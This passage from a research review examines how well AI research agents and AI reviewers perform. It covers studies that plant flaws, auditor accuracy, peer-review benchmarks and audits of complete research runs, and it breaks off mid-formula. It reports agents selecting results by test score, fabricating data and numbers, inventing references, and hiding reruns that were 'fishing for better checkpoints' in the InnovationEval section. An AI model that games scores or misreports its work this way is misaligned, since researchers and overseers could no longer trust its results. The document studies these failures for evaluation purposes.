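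The arithmetic still carries over, because it makes no assumption about the kind of task. It also suggests that self-judgement is safe to use when an external check follows it. If a model ranks twenty ideas and an external test then scores the top five, a bad ranking wastes some experiments and perhaps loses a good idea. No later check follows when the same model decides whether the final result is sound, so any errors it misses will go uncorrected.

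The miss rate $m$ for real research flaws, and in particular for the flaws that AI agents tend to produce, is still unknown. It can't be determined from the similarity studies, because two models with very similar errors may both miss few flaws or many. Estimating it requires results with known flaws, such as papers with deliberately planted errors, and referees that can run the code as well as read the text.

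## Experiments that plant flaws in automated research

To measure how often a research system makes a particular mistake, or how often a referee misses it, an experimenter has to know where the mistakes are. Nobody has a list of the mistakes in ordinary research, so researchers can give an AI system a task that makes a known error easy to commit, or put errors into finished work and count how many a reviewer finds.

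In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that start from a task description and produce a finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through the stages of a human research project, from literature review to report, and The AI Scientist v2 searches a tree of experiments. The researchers checked whether the systems choose easy benchmarks, train on test data, report only the more flattering metric, or use test scores to decide which experiment to write up.

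### A task with a known ceiling

If a research system reports 97% accuracy on a public benchmark such as CIFAR-10, its method may be good, its language model may have memorized a published recipe, or its code may leak test labels into training. We can't tell which from the score, because nobody knows the highest score a legitimate method could reach. The choice of benchmark is also ambiguous, since a system may pick CIFAR-10 because it is easy or because it is widely used.

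Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task that, as far as they know, appears nowhere on the internet. Each example is a row of symbols that vary in shape (triangle, square, circle or diamond) and colour. A hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and an even number of squares, its fourth symbol is red, and its first triangle comes before its first circle. The research system has to design a classifier, train and test it on labelled rows, and write up the results.

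Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could make the task harder by adding conditions or lengthening the rows. They could also flip a known share of the labels at random. If 20% of the test labels are flipped, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 80%, so a much higher score must come from something other than skill.

### Choices that follow the order of a list

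To study benchmark choice, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled them before every run. Each system had to pick four. In the main condition, it also saw a reference score for each dataset, presented as the best result so far. These scores were high for easy datasets and low for hard ones.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Without the reference scores, it did so in 79.6%. This did little harm in the experiment because the list was shuffled, so the first four datasets were a random mix of difficulties. It would do more harm with a sorted list, for instance one with the easiest datasets first.

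The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research ideas in each condition, and about a third of them named benchmarks. Without reference scores, its choices were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest. With reference scores, 47.1% were at the easiest level. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards easy benchmarks. That is probably right, but their prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to explain how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths". High reference scores are also harder to beat, so a system choosing benchmarks where it could easily improve on earlier results might have chosen the hard datasets.

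For the question about metrics, the researchers defined two equally reasonable ones. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more distinct shapes:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)},$$

where $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of distinct shapes in row $S_i$, and the indicator is 1 if the predicted label $\hat y_i$ matches the recorded label $y_i$. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The two metrics agree on clean data. To separate them, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, or all four colours. With the colour version, a simple classifier scored 66.6% on the shape metric and 61.6% on the colour metric, so a system could gain five points by reporting only the first.

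The metrics Agent Laboratory reported mostly depended on their order in the prompt. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, which was the more flattering one each time, but three runs are too few to establish cherry-picking. In 16 of its 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric and used something else, such as training loss. The prompt's wording, "metrics like" these two, left some room for substitutes. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately manipulated metrics.

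### Scores that should have been impossible

In the test for data leakage, each system did the research task 20 times with 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. The researchers did not mention the noise, but the reference score they gave was the highest an honest method could reach.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71% against a limit of 70%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the data, and an excess of one point on a small test set can easily be luck. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs. One was over by only 0.3 points, but three scored 100% and another 97.5%. Luo and colleagues found that in these runs the system had cut down the dataset or generated a new one, presumably without the planted noise. On the original test set, a classifier could have scored 100% only by memorizing the false labels.

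Agent Laboratory also made up data in one run, to prototype faster according to its logs. That run scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%, so its score would not have aroused suspicion. Agent Laboratory did not disclose what it had done in either of its two papers, and The AI Scientist v2 disclosed what it had done only some of the time.

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system trained on the test data. Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, reports the opposite, but neither published version of the study supports that. However, the ceiling reveals only large leaks. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, barely better than a coin flip, and leaked labels could have raised a score that low by ten points without taking it past the ceiling.

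### Swapping the test scores

In both systems, a language model chooses between the candidate experiments, which it should do without regard to their test scores. Agent Laboratory has it give each candidate a mark between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest, while The AI Scientist v2 shows it all the candidates together and asks for the best. Luo and colleagues tested whether the test scores influence this decision:

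1. They collected 20 research projects, each with five candidates. A candidate consisted of a plan, code and results, and the five candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.
2. They gave the five candidates to the system's own selection step, ten times per project, and recorded its choices.
3. They inverted the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score, and so on down the list. The training and validation scores stayed as they were.
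4. They ran the selection step again, another ten times per project.

Suppose the five candidates score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70% on both validation and test data. After the swap, their validation scores stay the same, but their test scores become 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90%. The table shows how often each system chose each candidate.

| Rank on validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
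|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In the original condition, the first candidate is the best on every measure, so the results can't show whether a system uses the test scores. The swap changed only the test scores, so a selection step that ignored them would make the same choices as before, apart from chance variation. Both systems changed their choices substantially, so the test scores must have caused the shift. The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the candidate with the worst validation results to choosing it about half the time.

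This happens because both systems give the test scores to the language model, which favours strong results. Developers could fix this by withholding those scores, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did in their hidden evaluation.

The 200 trials per condition for Agent Laboratory come from only 20 projects, so the result is less certain than the number of trials implies. Its 20 choices of the worst candidate could all have come from two projects. The swap also creates candidates with excellent validation scores and poor test scores, a pattern that would worry any researcher. The experiment therefore shows that test scores matter, but not how much they inflate the results in an ordinary paper.

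The formula for selection bias gives a rough estimate of the effect. Choosing the best of five equally good classifiers by test score adds about half a point to an accuracy of 80% with 10,000 test examples, the number used here, and over three points with 200. The flaw therefore does little harm on a large test set, but it does more if the system has also cut the data down without disclosing it.

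Both systems used language models from 2025 or earlier and were tested on a single family of tasks. Luo and colleagues expect the flaws to appear elsewhere, because none depends on coloured symbols. This argument is more convincing for some flaws than others. A better model may well stop picking the first four items on a list, but it will still receive the test scores if the system's code supplies them. Other kinds of misconduct also need testing. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) covers 11 kinds in 33 scenarios, including filling in missing data without disclosing it and reporting totals that nobody can trace to a source.

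### What an auditor can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a language model could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave an auditor (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) rules for recognizing the flaw, along with either the paper alone or the paper with the trace logs and code.

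| Flaw | Source of the flawed examples | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | The systems' own runs | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Selection by test score | The systems' own runs | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Metric misuse | Inserted by hand | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Data leakage | Inserted by hand | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| All four | | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. With only the paper, it caught 47% of the flawed projects and flagged 44% of the sound ones, which is little better than chance.

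These figures give a first estimate of the miss rate for research flaws. If 30% of projects are flawed and the auditor sees only papers, about 29% of the projects it passes are flawed, which is hardly better than no audit. If the auditor also sees logs and code, the share falls to 12%. But nearly half of the projects it flags would be sound, so someone would still have to check them.

The inserted flaws probably make the logs look more useful than they would be in practice. Accuracy rose by 25 and 35 points for the two flaws that the researchers inserted, and by 15 and 17 points for the two that arose naturally. To create data leakage, they edited the code so that the training data included the test set, and changed the logs to match. Such an edit would be obvious in the code but leave little or no sign in the paper. The printed prompt for selection by test score ends by asking about data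 leakage instead, which may also have lowered accuracy on that flaw.

The journal version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), reports a larger improvement, from 53.7% to 81.5%. It adds a fifth flaw, undisclosed changes to the dataset, with both natural and inserted examples. In both versions the auditor knew which flaw to look for, and Luo and colleagues caution that it is not a general-purpose auditor.

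An auditor who has the logs may still miss the relevant line. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audits of a research system called Kosmos, whose report gave the coverage of a dataset as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors running on the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the error. The true figure was in a separate file that the dataset's summary only pointed to.

### AI reviewers and errors on the page

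Most automated reviewers see only the paper, which matters less when the error is in the text. They have become much better at finding such errors.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs, as a test. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, while Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

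Jayaram and colleagues list the old 21.1% beside these results, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. Their grader was more lenient, and they left out the duplicated figures, on which o3 had failed completely. Given four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in the full collection. Only two of the 91 errors concern the design of an experiment, so we can learn little from either test about reviewing machine-learning experiments.

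Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 180 errors into 15 recent machine-learning preprints and another 177 into astrophysics papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included misquoted sources, wrong formulas, arithmetic mistakes and contradictions between sections. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with a 978-line prompt found 81.1% of the errors. Two smaller models that their developers had tuned for reviewing found under 3%.

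The instructions strongly affected how many errors the models found. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1% of the machine-learning errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 51.1% with the long prompt. Claude Code, which could run its own checks, went from 34.4% to 73.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues examined its astrophysics runs and found that it wrote no multi-line scripts with the short prompt and 21 with the long one, so a reviewer that can run code may still only read the paper. For the three models without tools, the long prompt also raised the share of wrong complaints about the unaltered machine-learning papers, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. GPT-5.5 made fewer wrong complaints with the long prompt (9 instead of 12), but its share still rose because its total number of complaints fell by almost half.

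Faulty reasoning seems harder to catch than a wrong number. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewers on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer caught 27% of the alterations. The reviewing component of The AI Scientist v2, running on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, caught 21%. The *ProReviewer* system recorded some errors in its working notes but left them out of its final review.

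Missing information can be even harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting sentences. The best of 11 systems found 71 of the errors, and all 11 together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported. Selection by test score leaves the same kind of gap in a paper, because the evidence is in the runs that the paper omits.

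Combining reviewers helped much more here than in the voting panels that Kohli studied, because an error counted as caught if any one reviewer found it. But the combined list also contains every reviewer's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Litvak planted the errors with Claude's help and checked only some of them by hand.

### Accounts of diligence and false alarms

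An AI system can also give its reviewer a written account of how carefully it worked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with five AI overseers and 4,551 judgments, in which such accounts made the overseers less likely to accept bad work.

The tasks involved restaurant recommendations, which are far from machine learning. An assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the overseer accepted or rejected the recommendation. Half the recommendations met every criterion, and the rest failed one. The overseer always saw customer reviews, including one that exposed the error if there was one. Chen and colleagues varied only the assistant's account of its work, which they call a procedural trace. The trace ranged from nothing to eight steps, including a specific claim to have double-checked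 the criterion that the bad recommendations failed.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level. But they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the longest account. This increase varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points, with no statistically clear trend.

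Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues measured the overseers' ability to distinguish good work from bad separately from the amount of doubt they needed before rejecting something. The ability hardly changed, but the overseers needed less doubt. At these rates, the detailed accounts would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence did not help identify its false alarms, since it averaged 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one. Some of the other overseers were noticeably less sure of their false alarms. Gemma 3, for example, averaged 76% when it wrongly rejected and 91% when it rightly accepted.

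Many of the false alarms in the results above arose because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. The models gave this as the reason for about 60% of them. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, that complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. But longer accounts still raised the false alarm rate in the three models other than Claude, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next.

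This is consistent with the finding that logs help auditors, because the accounts in this experiment were template-written claims that the assistant had done its checks, whereas a trace log records what a system ran. In Luo and colleagues' first test, adding logs and code reduced false alarms from 44% to 30%. Chen and colleagues also made every error visible in the reviews, so their experiment can't show whether a confident account would help hide an error that the overseer had to search for.

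## Audits of complete research runs done by AI

An audit of a complete research run checks the finished idea, code, results and paper for mistakes the AI system made without anyone planting them. Tests with planted flaws can't show which mistakes these are, because they only measure how often a reviewer catches a particular mistake chosen in advance. An audit has no list of known mistakes to check against, so what it finds depends on how thoroughly the auditors looked. They may only read the paper, or they may compare its numbers with the saved output, read the code, or run the experiments again.

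### A reviewer that reads only the paper

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, reviews its own papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the process. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the PDF and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It scores the paper, lists strengths and weaknesses, and votes to accept or reject. The program generates five such reviews, and the model, acting as a senior academic, then weighs them and makes the final decision.

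Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Their human baseline came from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which about 10% of submissions went to two independent committees. The human row in the table shows how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's.

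| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The program matches a second human committee on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on good and bad papers. But the committee mostly errs by rejecting good papers, while the program errs by accepting weak ones. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and would accept 32 of them, as ICLR's main conference did in 2025. At the 2025 rates, the program would accept about 62 papers, including 35 that the conference would have rejected. A second human committee would accept about 27, including 12 that the conference would have rejected. Accepting weak papers is the more harmful error in a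 loop that uses the program to decide which results are sound.

Lu and colleagues also report that the program had a higher F1 score than people (0.62 against 0.49). F1 combines the share of acceptances that were right with the share of good papers that were accepted. It rises when a pool contains more good papers, and random decisions on the pool the program reviewed scored 0.47, so part of the program's advantage comes from the choice of papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two conferences had different submissions and that the comparison is inexact.

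The reviewer then scored papers that The AI Scientist wrote with a range of language models. Papers from newer models scored higher, as did papers from runs with more experiments. Newer models probably write better papers, but the reviewer is itself a language model and never sees the code. Its scores could also rise because the papers read more like text that language models rate highly.

An earlier version of the reviewer was too harsh. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave it ten human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are too few to estimate a rate, but changing the model and prompt can evidently make a harsh reviewer lenient.

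### One workshop paper out of three

With the organizers' consent, Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop on deep-learning ideas that had not worked as hoped. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the system's three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the top-scoring paper, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-written paper.

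An AI system can write a paper that experts find adequate when they read it as they would any other workshop submission, but one success in three attempts gives almost no information about how often this happens. If each paper had the same independent chance of passing, the result would be compatible with any chance from about 1% to 91%. The bar was also fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would produce about two acceptances on average. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

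Lu and colleagues' own filtering is a bigger problem for the claim of full automation. They picked out promising outputs by hand at every stage and chose the final three papers partly by checking that the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors. They did not edit the papers, and they point out that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same three, along with others. However, an unattended system has nobody to make that selection, and a reviewer that reads only PDFs can't make it without seeing the code. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementation among the system's common failures, so the workshop reviewers saw only papers that people had already screened for a frequent and serious fault.

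Fujimura (2026) dealt with selection in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* by reporting every run. After 13 development runs, the system completed five runs, each going from choosing a question to a revised paper with no research input from people. Before each revision, a reviewer from another model family reran the study from its records, which is a much stronger check than reading a PDF. However, the AI reviewers who judged the papers to be at or near workshop level had read only the papers.

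### Papers that don't match their own results

Beel and colleagues tested the first version of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, without filtering its output. They gave it working code for a film-recommendation algorithm and two starting ideas, and asked for research on saving energy. The system added ten ideas and labelled all twelve as novel, although several were well known. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

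One of the experiments concerned cross-validation, which trains a model several times, holds out a different part of the data each time, and averages the scores. It aimed to save computing time by adjusting the number of parts. The experiment was supposed to compare two, three, four and five parts, but the system's code used two throughout. The system also failed to rerun the ordinary method for comparison. The paper still presented the new method as more accurate, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can only save computation. In another paper, the system claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

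The built-in reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed all the serious faults, including invented numbers. It often criticized the papers for using one small dataset, which Beel and colleagues had supplied. An agent that followed this advice would look for a second dataset and leave the invented numbers in place.

That study covers one topic and a language model that is long obsolete. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with three newer agents: Codex running on GPT-5.4, Kimi Code on K2.5 and Claude Code on Opus 4.6. Each agent received short guidelines and worked three times on each of 13 areas of computer science, from compilers to computer vision. This produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

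The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing program, first scored the papers from the text alone, on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers went through each paper and its files together. They concentrated on facts that anyone can verify, such as whether a reported number matched the results file and whether a cited paper existed.

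| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers whose numbers didn't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

On text alone, Claude Code's average score lies between those of rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers from ICLR 2025. This is weak evidence that its papers are good, because the reviewing program separated the accepted and rejected human papers by only 0.25 points, whereas human reviewers had separated the same papers by 1.52. When Zhang and colleagues classified the program's written reviews as favourable or unfavourable, 52% of the rejected human papers had favourable ones. The AI Scientist's reviewer also accepted 52% of rejected papers from 2025.

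The program scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's, although about six times as many of Claude Code's papers contained numbers that didn't match the files. When the reviewers had the code and logs, the difference shrank to about a tenth of a point. The drop in scores can't be attributed to the extra evidence alone, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. To isolate the effect of the evidence, Zhang and colleagues would have needed the same three agents to review the papers without the files. The mismatch rates don't have this weakness, because people compared the papers' numbers directly with the files.

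Zhang and colleagues sort the failures of rigour into three kinds:

- Fabricated results, where the numbers in the paper differ from the files. These were most common with Kimi Code.
- Underpowered experiments, which test one small dataset and one model. These were typical of Codex, which often called its papers pilot studies.
- Mismatches between plan and execution, where the experiment leaves out parts of the method that the agent had set out to test.

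A careful reader can spot an underpowered experiment from the amount of data reported in the paper. Fabricated numbers and missing components usually can't be detected without the run's files. A reviewer that sees only the text will therefore criticize an agent for admitting that its study is small and give full credit to one that invents a larger result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference. They connect Kimi Code's fabrications to its short runs, which averaged 4.1 hours, against 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. Skipped experiments would explain both the short runs and the invented numbers. But Codex took about half as long as Claude Code and had far fewer mismatches, so run length is at most part of the explanation.

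Reported failure rates were even higher in a newer benchmark, Into the Unknown, in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of the 135 submissions met all of the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, in several cases because an agent described experiments that never took place. GPT-6 Astra did best. These figures deserve some caution because they come from Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a French news summary that AI agents wrote and published without a human reading it first.

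### Running the referees' objections

A reviewer who has the files can also test a criticism by running an experiment. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv, tried this on a large scale. Maier (2026) summarizes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a preprint server and reviewed one another. People chose the topics and paid for the computing but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

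One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each paper. The whole operation cost $52.65 for 1,408 reviews. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, the referees caught the flaw in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, apparently because these openly described the limitation, whether or not it still mattered. The referees were therefore right about 69% of the flawed drafts and 38% of the corrected ones, which is, on average, little better than guessing.

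A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by writing scripts that checked them against the data saved with each study. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

A major criticism had about an even chance of changing the conclusion, so it was worth testing. This doesn't mean that half of the studies were wrong, because one study can attract several criticisms and a sound study may attract none. A loop that acted on every major criticism without testing it would discard a sound conclusion about as often as a false one. Ignoring them all would leave 77 objections that the data supported unaddressed. Some objections that the referees labeled "minor" also turned out to be fatal, so the labels are not a safe guide to which objections to test.

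Running code helps only if the code tests the right thing. In other audits, agents recomputed headline numbers from the saved output files, and every claim they tested held up. But when the journal's referees were unavailable for a while, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious gap between code and claim in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
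- One prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

In the last case, the saved output would contain the correct answers, so recomputing the accuracy from it would reproduce the false result exactly. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into a study it had submitted, and withdrew the study. The accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, and the lower figure was not significantly better than chance.

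The same study compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints. The agents' papers scored about two points higher on rigour (on a 10-point scale) and 0.39 lower on novelty. The whole advantage came from one laboratory with a structured replication procedure, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Two Gemini models rated the papers from their text alone. All 21 text-only judges tested elsewhere in the study failed a basic check against papers with scrambled word order, so these comparisons are weak evidence about either kind of paper. Many of the agents also ran on models from the same families and shared blind spots, as the studies of correlated errors would predict.

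A separate comparison, which relied less on general ratings, covered continual learning, where models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of the agents' 125 main studies on the subject, 11% proposed a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 76% of 166 human conference papers. Conferences select for such successes, so the human figure would be lower if it included all the research people attempted.

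### When "no significant difference" becomes "no effect"

The agents in that study reported failures readily. Only 22.6% of the papers reported support for the main hypothesis, which suggests little pressure to produce positive results. The agents were much worse at interpreting failures. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a statistically nonsignificant difference as proof of no effect.

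Suppose an agent tests a new training method on 200 questions. The old model answers 70% correctly and the new one 72%. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200}} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −7 to +11 points. The agent may correctly write that it found no significant difference. If it writes that the method doesn't work, it rules out an eleven-point gain that its data allow.

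A claim of no effect requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect worth having. With 10,000 questions and the same accuracies, the standard error would be about 0.64 points and the interval would run from 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the two-point difference would count as a real improvement.

A research loop that misreads a null result can abandon a useful change and carry the mistake into later experiments. A system like Arbor stores lessons from failed experiments and uses them to decide which ideas to pursue, so a false "this doesn't work" can rule out a whole branch of ideas. Later results won't correct the mistake, because the loop won't try the idea again. Selection bias causes a different error, in which the loop keeps changes that don't help.

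Some of the agents' null results had causes unrelated to the models. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

### Identical reruns at Epoch AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The test measures whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as a particular technique from a recent human paper that the agent has never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and report a method that beat a strong existing baseline.

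Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but its method slowed training considerably. In a fair comparison, with equal training time, the part of its result that counted was 15% of SDPO's gain, and that part seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to the model. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

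Both models reported better results than these. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. This is ordinary selection bias, and an external score could not have prevented it because the luck came from the training runs.

Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models had recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. Owen and Bye think this was probably score gaming, but they can't tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the reason, readers can't correct for the selection because the write-ups don't give the number of runs.

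The write-ups also exaggerated the methods' novelty, possibly without including a single false sentence. They gave long explanations of mechanisms that contributed little, but barely mentioned the earlier work that the models had drawn on.

Before Epoch AI published the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. It had also searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO too but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the original paper. No model matched the paper's result, which suggests that these models still have difficulty carrying out a research idea even when they don't need to invent it.

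This test used one task and one human paper as the standard, and Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Most human projects with the same aim and budget would probably not have produced SDPO either, so the test shows that the agents fell short of a good published result, not that they did worse than a typical researcher. The models also have successors now. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two successors and four other models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Because these were office tasks, the result doesn't show whether newer models still hide reruns.

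### Asking the people who wrote the original

A group that includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compared agents with people in another way, which it calls shadow evaluation. The group took the research questions from two human-written NeurIPS submissions, had an AI system do its own project on each, and asked the original authors to assess the results. The authors had spent months on the same problem and knew where the difficulties were, while conference reviewers have only a few hours to review many papers.

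The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of *Nature*'s news report. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. The authors gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors. It also caught some of the claims it had invented and did not game its scores. But it committed to a hypothesis too early and did not revisit it when the method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused.

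The shadow evaluation found no score gaming, whereas in InnovationEval both models looked for runs that scored well by chance. One possible reason is that the task in InnovationEval was to beat a number, while the task in the shadow evaluation was to write a good paper. The models and instructions differed too, so this is only a guess.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges weren't neutral. Someone who has solved a problem one way may undervalue a different approach, particularly when they know a machine produced it. Some other researchers blame the software around the model and expect stricter controls to fix part of the problem. Kapoor's group is still improving its own software.

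The group's paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), lists how earlier projects judged their results. Most of these projects, including Karpathy's autoresearch, used an automatic score, so they tested whether agents can optimize a number but not whether agents can decide what is worth measuring.

### High scores that don't carry over

The most successful run on an automatic score came from Anthropic. Its researchers asked how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" model labels the training data for a stronger "student". If the student simply imitates the teacher, it learns the teacher's mistakes as well. The aim is to find a training method that brings out what the student could have learned from correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

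$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}},$$

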